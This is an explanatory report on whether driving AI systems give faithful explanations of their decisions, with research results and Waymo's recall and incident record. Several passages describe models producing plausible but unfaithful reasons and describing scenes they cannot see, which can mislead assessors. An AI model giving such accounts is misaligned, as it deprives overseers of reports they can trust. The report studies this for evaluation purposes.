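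Explanations in sentences are easier for the public to understand. In 2023, the British developer Wayve introduced LINGO-1, a model that commented on driving but didn't control the car. Its commentary couldn't reveal why the separate system driving the car braked. LINGO-2 followed in 2024 and produced both a commentary and a driving path, so its commentary might have some connection to the cause of its driving decisions.

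### How a driving model produces a reason

In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the chip company NVIDIA describes a vision-language-action model that produces a reason before it produces a path:

1. The model converts camera images and the car's recent movements into tokens, the units that a language model processes.
2. A language model that can also process images generates a short reason, one token at a time, such as a sentence about slowing for a pedestrian on a crossing.
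3. A second network starts from random values for acceleration and steering, and refines them in ten steps into a path for roughly the next six seconds. It uses the images, the car's movements and the reason.

The whole process takes about a tenth of a second. The second network receives both the images and the written reason, so the pedestrian can affect the path in two ways. The model may mention him in the written reason, which may then lead the second network to slow the car. Or the second network may slow the car based on the images alone, in which case the written reason has no effect on the decision.

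The model learned to give reasons from 700,000 labelled video segments. A human labeller first watches two seconds of driving and notes anything that might matter, such as a stopped lorry. She then watches the next six seconds, picks the driver's decision from a fixed list, and writes a sentence linking it to what was visible beforehand. This order prevents her from citing something that hadn't happened yet. Other AI models, such as GPT-5, label most of the segments in a similar way, and humans check roughly a tenth of the labels.

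These labels are reasonable guesses about why someone braked. But the labeller can't know what the driver was thinking, and a driver who reacted to a glance might not have known the reason herself. The model therefore learns to produce reasons that an observer would find convincing.

Training on reasons improved the driving. On difficult recorded scenes, it reduced the average distance from the human driver's path from 0.99 metres to 0.87, counting the best of six predicted paths. In NVIDIA's simulations of 75 demanding scenarios, the model left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters than a version that produced only paths. The reasons may have helped by drawing the model's attention to the right objects during training, which would be a benefit even if the sentence it generates on a particular drive has no effect.

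### Scoring the reasons

NVIDIA first checked the quality of its labels by having GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about whether a label gave the right decision, the right causes and a valid link between them. GPT-5 agreed with human evaluators 92% of the time. As with driving examiners, that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much agreement to expect by chance.

NVIDIA then trained the model further by rewarding good outputs. A large reasoning model compared each reason with the label and scored it from 0 to 5. A separate program checked whether the manoeuvre in the reason matched the path, and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A third reward scored the path itself, partly on whether it avoided collisions and jerky movements. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that this training improved the quality of the reasons by 45% and their consistency with the path by 37%.

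Neither score shows what caused the manoeuvre. The model can get a 5 by producing the reason a labeller would have written, regardless of why the car slowed down. It can also get full marks for consistency if the sentence and the path both involve slowing, even when the sentence mentions a pedestrian and the car slowed because the road narrowed. That explanation would be plausible but not faithful, because a faithful explanation must report what actually caused the decision.

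### Answers without a picture

One sign of an unfaithful explanation is that it stays the same when the evidence is removed. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested this with DriveBench, a set of 19,200 images and 20,498 question-answer pairs. They asked 12 vision-language models what other road users were doing and would do next, and how the car should respond. Each model saw clear images, then images with one of 15 kinds of damage, such as fog, darkness or a failed camera, and finally only black images.

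GPT-4o answered 59.0% of the multiple-choice perception questions correctly with clear images and 59.5% with black images. Guessing at random among three options would give about 33%, and people who saw the clear images got 93.3%. The models could often guess the answer because the questions included which camera had captured an object and where it was in the picture, and because most traffic is going straight ahead. Xie and colleagues had rebalanced the answers to make guessing "straight ahead" less successful.

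Two equal averages don't prove that the pictures had no effect, since GPT-4o may have got different questions right each time. Some other models clearly did use the pictures. The largest model tested, Qwen2-VL with 72 billion parameters, fell from 60.0% to 23.5% without them. But models also described scenes they couldn't see, which is worrying for anyone relying on their explanations. They often didn't admit that they couldn't tell unless the question mentioned the damage to the image. An automatic grader scored GPT-4o's driving advice 73 out of 100 without images and 76 with them, so an assessor who only reads explanations could be fooled too.

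These models date from 2024 or earlier, and most were not built for driving. Researchers have since made the tests harder. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a test that covers less orderly traffic, with 20 kinds of disturbance, and scores a model's reasoning as well as its decisions.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 newer models could tell which objects in a scene matter to the car. It calls an object "active" if removing it would change the car's speed, acceleration or heading, and "dormant" if it doesn't matter now but could within half a second, like a pedestrian standing at the kerb. Every other object is a "distractor". Dormant objects are the closest to what intuition is about, and the models answered only 48.5% of the questions about them correctly on average. The best model scored 70.6% on the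 whole test, where guessing would score 45.8%.

Alpamayo-1.5, NVIDIA's 2026 successor to Alpamayo-R1, scored 36.9%, while the general-purpose model that Chembu and colleagues matched with it had the top score. Formatting may explain some of the difference, because they marked an answer wrong if their software couldn't read it. They also found almost no correlation (−0.1) between a model's score on the questions and the error in its driving paths, and concluded that language and driving are "statistically decoupled". Thirteen models are too few to support that conclusion, because the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5.

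### Changing the stated cause

To find out whether an explanation is faithful, a tester can change the stated cause and see whether the action changes. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second when a pedestrian on the pavement glances round. The model produces the sentence "Slow down because the pedestrian may cross", and its path slows the car by 1 m/s². Over six seconds, the car will cover 42 metres instead of 60. The tester then runs the same scene with one change at a time, and gets these results (invented for illustration):

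| Change | Distance covered in six seconds |
|---|---|
| None | 42 m |
| Sentence reworded with the same meaning | 43 m |
| Sentence replaced with "Keep speed because the road is clear" | 44 m |
| Pedestrian erased from the images | 60 m |
| Litter bin erased from the images | 42 m |
| Pedestrian still there, but looking straight ahead | 58 m |

The car no longer slows when the pedestrian is erased, and erasing the bin makes no difference, so the pedestrian caused the slowing. Turning his head has nearly the same effect as erasing him, which is good evidence that the car responded to his glance, though its explanation didn't mention it. Replacing the explanation with its opposite moves the path only a metre more than a harmless rewording does, so the car hardly used the explanation. The explanation was true this time, but the images produced the slowing more or less independently of it, so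 it could be wrong in another scene.

If the car had still covered only 43 metres without the pedestrian, the explanation would probably have been false. Perhaps the car slows on any street with parked cars on both sides. But before concluding that the explanation was false, the tester would have to rule out a second cause that was enough on its own to slow the car. If a traffic light ahead was also turning red, the car would have slowed with or without the pedestrian, but he could still have been one of the reasons.

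*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) reports that when researchers masked objects in driving scenes, people changed their decisions only if the masked object was a cause of the decision. The vision-language models changed theirs about as often when the masked object was irrelevant as when it was relevant.

### What the test found in four driving models

The most direct results come from Manalu, Wazir and colleagues' *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026). They edited the sentences that four models had generated and measured how far the path moved on average. To isolate the effect of meaning, they subtracted the movement caused by rewording the sentences without changing their meaning. For comparison, they also blanked the cameras.

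| Model | Path moves when the sentence gives a different decision | Path moves when the sentence is missing | Path moves when the cameras are blank | Path goes to the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.26 m | 0.67 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| ORION | −0.02 m | 0.18 m | 2.41 m | too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 m | 0.22 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.64 m | under 0.01 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

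For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of a sentence mattered more than its meaning. Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to meaning, but a different decision still moved its path only about a fifth as far as blank cameras did. Chembu and colleagues had found no effect when they gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasons, but they tested only one scene. The average from Manalu and colleagues is better evidence because it draws on 349 recorded driving events.

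AutoVLA shows why consistency between a system's explanations and its driving is a poor substitute for faithfulness. Its path matched the side it had stated in 89% of cases, but giving it a different decision barely changed the path. Its explanations and paths probably agree because both depend on the same images and driving instructions.

The two Alpamayo models went to the stated side about half the time, no better than chance. This may understate their consistency, because Manalu and colleagues compared the sentence with where the path ended. Many of NVIDIA's sideways manoeuvres are "nudges", in which the car moves over briefly to pass an obstacle and then returns. A car that nudged left as stated could end the path back in the middle of its lane, or on the right because of a bend. The Alpamayo-R1 they tested also lacked the extra training that rewards consistency, though Alpamayo-1.5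 had received further training of that general kind.

Manalu and colleagues also erased the object cited in a model's stated reason. They used an image editor that also removes shadows and reflections, and they discarded scenes where the edit left visible traces. For all three models tested this way, the new reason never mentioned the erased object. But the new path didn't always match the new reason. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's reason changed from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left for another vehicle, while its path stayed almost the same.

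A regulator could turn this test into a requirement. For example, it could use 100 simulated scenes in which the vehicle gives an object as its reason for slowing. In at least 90 of them, erasing that object would have to remove at least half of the slowing, and erasing an unrelated object would have to change the slowing by no more than a tenth. The behaviour is observable, the pass criterion is explicit, and two laboratories with the same simulator should get the same result. However, the requirement would cover only the accuracy of the explanations, so a vehicle could pass by accurately explaining terrible decisions.

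### Whether explanations help people judge

An explanation could help an assessor notice bad driving, or it could just make her more inclined to approve the system. Experiments outside driving give reason to worry that it would do the latter. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people classified reviews and answered law school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether or not the answers were right. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), people estimated apartment prices with help from a simple model. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at spotting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

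A trained assessor with time to investigate may do better than these volunteers. Regulators could test this by showing assessors recordings of good and bad driving, with explanations for half the recordings. If explanations raised the approval rate from 80% to 90% for good drives and from 20% to 30% for bad ones, the assessors would trust the vehicles more but be no better at telling good driving from bad. Regulators could say that explanations helped only if approval of bad drives fell, or at least rose by less than approval of good ones.

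The Department for Transport reports that participants in the British workshops said they might not look at all the data on an automated vehicle, but that its availability reassured them. They also said they distrusted information directly from manufacturers. A manufacturer could therefore gain public trust by publishing thousands of fluent explanations that nobody has checked, unless an independent body runs the tests.

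### From an explanation to the next test

Explanations are most useful as suggestions about what to test. If a vehicle stops at a flood and gives standing water as the reason, an assessor can test this by changing the colour of the water, draining it, or leaving it and removing the reflections. After a near miss with a cyclist, the assessor can use the logs to find out whether the system failed to detect the cyclist, expected the cyclist to wait, or predicted the cyclist's movement correctly and still chose a bad path. Each fault needs a different repair and different new scenarios. From behaviour alone, the assessor might need hundreds of runs to tell these faults apart.

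A vehicle that gives a good reason for its decision at one flood may not recognise the next one. It might mistake brown water for wet tarmac, output "Keep speed because the road is clear", and drive in. If that mistake is why it kept going, the explanation is faithful to the decision even though the road is flooded.

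## What vehicles on the road have shown

Waymo's taxis carry passengers through ordinary traffic in more than ten American cities, and their trips provide a record of how they behave in situations no tester chose. They crash much less often than people do, but they have also driven into floodwater, past stopped school buses and between the cones of a closed lane, which careful drivers rarely do.

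### Fewer crashes

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers.

The hard part was deciding which crashes to count. Companies have to report ADS crashes to NHTSA, until 2025 including trivial ones such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, whereas people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They counted a crash if an airbag went off, but not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) calls this a "common-sense standard".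 Using it means that even the crash rate depends partly on human judgement.

Only 22% of the 736 public-road crashes examined, from all companies, met the standard. Of these, 64 involved a driverless Waymo car. Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles without a human driver, which gives 1.28 crashes per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, according to Smart Cities Dive, based on about 222 billion miles in the same places and years.

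| Type of crash or place | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 68% lower |
| Crashes with an injury | 81% lower |
| Waymo car runs into the back of another vehicle | 91% lower |
| Another vehicle runs into the back of a Waymo car | 40% lower |
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin (few miles) | 4% higher |

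Chance can't explain the overall difference. The margin of error on Waymo's 64 crashes runs from about 49 to 82, so the true reduction is probably between 60% and 76%. Mistakes in sorting the crashes are unlikely to explain it either, because the researchers would have had to overlook about 140 of the 203 crashes expected at the human rate. If anything, the method slightly understates Waymo's advantage, because people often fail to report crashes that a reasonable person would report.

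The comparison is with all human drivers, though. A British regulator would need the crash rate of careful and competent drivers, which nobody has measured. If they crash half as often as the average driver, Waymo's rate is still 37% lower than theirs, but if they crash a quarter as often, Waymo's rate is higher.

The data also ended before Waymo opened its freeway service in 2025, so the study offers little evidence about freeways, where some of the worst failures happened later. It covers only one company. Cruise had 50 reportable crashes and Zoox had 10, but neither published its mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Teoh and colleagues don't think researchers can keep reading crash descriptions by hand as fleets grow.

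Waymo claims that its cars have 92% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, but safety advocates object that the data is incomplete (Hawkins, 2026, *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*). An earlier peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025) found an 85% reduction over 56.7 million miles. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, but the rate per mile is falling, according to an analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

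### A real flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross. The car slowed down and drove in, and the water swept it into a creek.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles for a defect that its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), describes as the vehicle slowing but not stopping for a "potentially untraversable flooded lane" on faster roads. A recall of this kind is a formal admission of a defect, which the company can usually deal with by changing software without bringing the cars in.

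The car had detected the danger, so the failure was in its decision-making rather than its perception. A requirement to stop before standing water unless the vehicle has established that the water is shallow would have prohibited what this car did. A tester could probably have found the fault by running the car through a flooded section of track at 40 mph as well as at walking pace.

Waymo hadn't yet developed a permanent remedy, so in the interim it changed its maps and weather controls to keep cars away from fast roads when flooding was likely. NHTSA replied that the company would have to amend its filing to describe the permanent remedy. In May, another car drove into a flooded road in Atlanta. The National Weather Service, whose alerts Waymo uses to plan for floods, had not yet issued a warning, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods*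 (2026). The car therefore still had to recognise the flood itself, despite Waymo's new limits on where its cars drove.

One Atlanta passenger told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that her taxi got stuck in water three times. It first pulled into a flooded church car park. About 15 minutes later it entered a flooded road at normal speed, and then it stopped again in water under a bridge. Reporters asked Waymo what a car would do if a burst water main flooded the street, and the company didn't answer. No weather alert would help in that case, but the driver in the first section would treat the water like any other flood.

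### Waiting for the school bus

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped or nearly stopped, then drove on while the arm was still out. Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

The company had designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In August 2025, it released a version with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. The new method sometimes led the software to calculate that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, so the car moved off.

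Not holding up a bus is considerate, and a panel of assessors might well have praised it in other situations. But Waymo's system mistakenly ranked it above waiting for children to cross. In rulebook terms, two reasonable rules were in the wrong order, and Waymo fixed this by changing the order.

The rule about priority vehicles had been in the software before August without causing this behaviour. The conflict appeared only when engineers changed the predictions, so a thousand passed tests in school-bus scenarios in July would have been out of date by September.

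### Firefighters, police and a hidden officer

On 8 July 2026, the head of NHTSA wrote to all developers of driverless systems about a "clear pattern" of their vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. The agency had documented vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to recognise flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. NHTSA (2026) said that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases" and that a system unable to respond to them appropriately has a functional insufficiency.

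The letter doesn't give the number of incidents or name a company, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. It also relies on words such as "safely" and "appropriately", which NHTSA will have to replace when it writes its planned performance standards.

A crash two months earlier is easier to learn from. A police officer directing traffic by hand at a junction signalled a Waymo taxi to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from the car, the junction appeared clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. These details come from *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a summary of the recall filing on the enthusiast site AutoSpies. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, supports the main point.

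A driver knows that an order to stop still applies when the person who gave it is out of sight. This is so obvious that nobody would think to put it in the Highway Code. A requirement could now state that the vehicle shall stay stopped until someone waves it on, but it would also have to cover cases where the officer drives away without doing so.

### Why both records can be true

In October 2025, NHTSA said the Waymo system was driving about two million miles a week. At that pace, the fleet covers 10 million miles in five weeks. At the rates in the IIHS study, it would have about 13 reportable crashes over that distance, and human drivers would have about 41.

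In just over five weeks in April and May 2026, Waymo recorded 13 cases of its cars entering freeway construction zones. A car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anything adds nothing to the crash count. Even if all 13 cases had each led to an additional reportable crash, the total would have been 26, still well below 41. The fleet could therefore have a much better crash rate than human drivers while still having a serious problem with construction zones.

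Crash counts also leave out harm that a vehicle causes without crashing. If a taxi blocks an ambulance for three minutes and the patient dies in hospital, the death isn't counted. Crash counts also give equal weight to a collision that sets off an airbag and one that kills three road workers. Counting injuries separately helps, but deaths among road workers are too rare to show up in 50 million miles.

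The list of failures has the opposite weakness, because it rarely shows how often each failure happens. People also drive into floods and pass stopped school buses. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass stopped school buses before it decided on the recall, but the company left those figures out of its filing. Readers therefore can't tell from the filing whether Waymo's cars did this more often than people do.

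The most useful violation rate would be per encounter rather than per mile. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 stopped school buses in 10 million miles and illegally passes 20 of them. It gets one encounter in 50 wrong, but its record looks excellent when measured by distance, at only two violations per million miles. A regulator could require companies to report how many stopped buses their cars met and how many they passed illegally, since the cars' recordings should show every encounter.

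The crash record is more relevant to intuition, but still incomplete. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo taxi hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The company said the child had minor injuries. NHTSA noted that it was drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. This crash appears in the statistics as one injury crash, which doesn't show whether a careful driver would already have been crawling past those cars. Comparison with a reference driver model can't show this either if the simulation starts when the child appears.

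### How the cars look to other road users

Some failures of judgement are too small to lead to a crash report or a recall. *The Halting Problem* (Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen, 2023) looked for them in videos people had uploaded of Waymo cars and of Teslas running "Full Self-Driving", which a human has to supervise. The paper studied how road users yield to one another and identified five elements of movement they use to do it: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. Drivers can combine these to offer to wait, accept someone else's offer or show that they are in a hurry. The paper found that the cars still struggled with some of these elements.

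A driver who stops a few metres before a crossing is usually letting pedestrians go first. A driverless car might stop in the same place because its software hasn't chosen a path. If a pedestrian takes this as an offer to cross and steps out just as the car moves off, each has misjudged what the other would do, and both may then stop and try again.

Uploaded videos can show that a kind of failure exists, but not how common it is, because people don't upload uneventful journeys. The IIHS figures offer a partial check, since frequent unexpected stops should lead to more rear-end crashes. Other drivers rear-ended driverless cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven ones. Drivers may leave extra room behind a car with a large sensor on its roof, but the hesitations apparently weren't causing many crashes.

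Waymo's cars could still misread other people's movements in late 2026. On 6 November, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway with a "traffic break", in which patrol cars drive slowly in front of everyone else. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, an Associated Press report in The Straits Times, describes widely shared footage of a Waymo car trying to get past them. The officers were giving an order mostly through speed and position, two of the elements in the 2023 study. One clip can't show whether Waymo's cars have improved since that study. Finding out would take a new study with a fair sample of encounters.

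### From cones to a requirement

The construction-zone failures show how an incident becomes a requirement and how much that requirement covers. Waymo gave most of the early history in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

1. On 11 and 19 April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones six times. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars respond to closures.
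2. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.
3. On 8 June, its safety board decided on a recall, which covered 3,871 vehicles. The company gave two causes: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it put avoiding some other hazard first.
4. Between 16 and 29 June, Waymo installed new software. It was better at recognising construction zones, gave them higher priority over other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Remote staff could also do more to help. Freeway service started to resume on 25 June.

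The main parts of this remedy might be written as the requirements "The vehicle shall not enter a freeway lane closed by cones" and "The vehicle shall slow to *X* mph when it detects that it may be in a construction zone."

The first rule is close to verifiable. A camera can record whether the car went in, and assessors will agree once the rule specifies how far apart the cones can be. The second applies only when the vehicle detects a zone, so a car that fails to detect the cones complies even at 65 mph. A tester would have to tie that rule to something on the road, such as the first warning sign, instead of to the software's output.

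The recall filing contains neither a value for *X* nor a detection rate. Waymo may have had strict internal criteria, but an outsider reading the filing in July could only wait to see whether the fix worked.

Waiting for new incidents is a slow way to find out whether the fix worked. The 13 events happened on just three days, because cars with the same software met the same closures and made the same mistake. Human drivers' mistakes are more scattered, but these 13 events may be evidence about only three or so road layouts. A period without incidents afterwards may just mean that no similar layout came up. If one comes up at random every two months on average, a fleet whose fix did nothing still has a 22% chance (e^(−1.5)) of going three months without an incident.

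The fix didn't solve the problem. Waymo's later filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to AutoSpies. In one, on 5 November, three taxis entered an active construction closure near Burlingame. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions", in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo replied that the recent construction-zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions. It stopped freeway service nationwide and filed another recall, and in late November it was still working on a remedy.

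### Common sense, or a longer list

Waymo told Engadget that its recalls are "standard steps" in refining its technology (*Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). This description has some merit, because people also acquire common sense partly by making mistakes. When one driver learns not to trust a flooded road, other drivers don't learn it too, but when Waymo fixes a fault, every car in its fleet gets the fix.

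Some of the fixes also cover more than the incidents that prompted them. Slowing down when the car *may* be in a construction zone is a sensible response to uncertainty, and it could work for layouts that nobody has tested. It is closer to how a careful driver behaves than adding another closed ramp to the map is.

The school-bus fix is the best test of whether a correction lasts, because it has been in use the longest. Waymo finished installing it on 17 November 2025. In December, the company said the changes were sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). More incidents with school buses occurred in Austin in January, and the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, is still examining them. In November 2026,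 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the fix was installed. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to the Reuters report *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, published in The Straits Times.

If Waymo is right, its engineers solved the problem, but only after more than one attempt. The absence of citations is only moderately good evidence of this, since schools close for the summer and a car gets a citation only if somebody reports it or a camera records it. The original fix corrected the conflict that engineers had found between two rules. The later incidents suggest that the cars also passed buses for other reasons.

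Regulators could use the Good–Turing estimate, which statisticians use to work out how many species a survey has missed, to measure whether the list of failure types is nearly complete. If a regulator has recorded *N* failures and *n* of them are of a kind that has occurred only once, the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is roughly *n*/*N*. For a fleet that has had 40 failures, 12 of them one-offs, that chance is about 30%. If a few years later the fleet has had 200 failures, 10 of them one-offs, the chance has fallen to about 5%, and the list is nearly complete for the conditions in which the fleet drives.

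If seven cars make the same mistake in one night, the regulator would have to count that as one failure, and someone would have to decide what makes two failures the same kind. Driving round a police traffic break and driving between cones, for example, might be one kind or two. The estimate also doesn't measure how serious the unobserved kinds are. But it can be calculated from incident reports, and a company that claims its cars are acquiring general judgement should be willing to predict that the figure will fall.

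A quicker check is to test each fix on cases that resemble the incident but that the engineers haven't seen. After the flood remedy, a tester could use a road flooded by a burst water main on a sunny day. After the hand-signal update, which Waymo completed on 6 November 2026, the tester could hide the officer behind a lorry for ten seconds, then for a minute, or replace the officer with a road worker holding a sign. If the car handles these cases as well as the original, the fix works for more than the incident that prompted it.

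So far, the public record fits the longer list better. The interim flood remedy relied on weather alerts and failed when a flood came before an alert. The construction-zone remedy was broader, but it failed within months. California's DMV won't lift its ban until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and "other roadway situations". The last category has no obvious limit, and the DMV hasn't publicly said what evidence would be enough.
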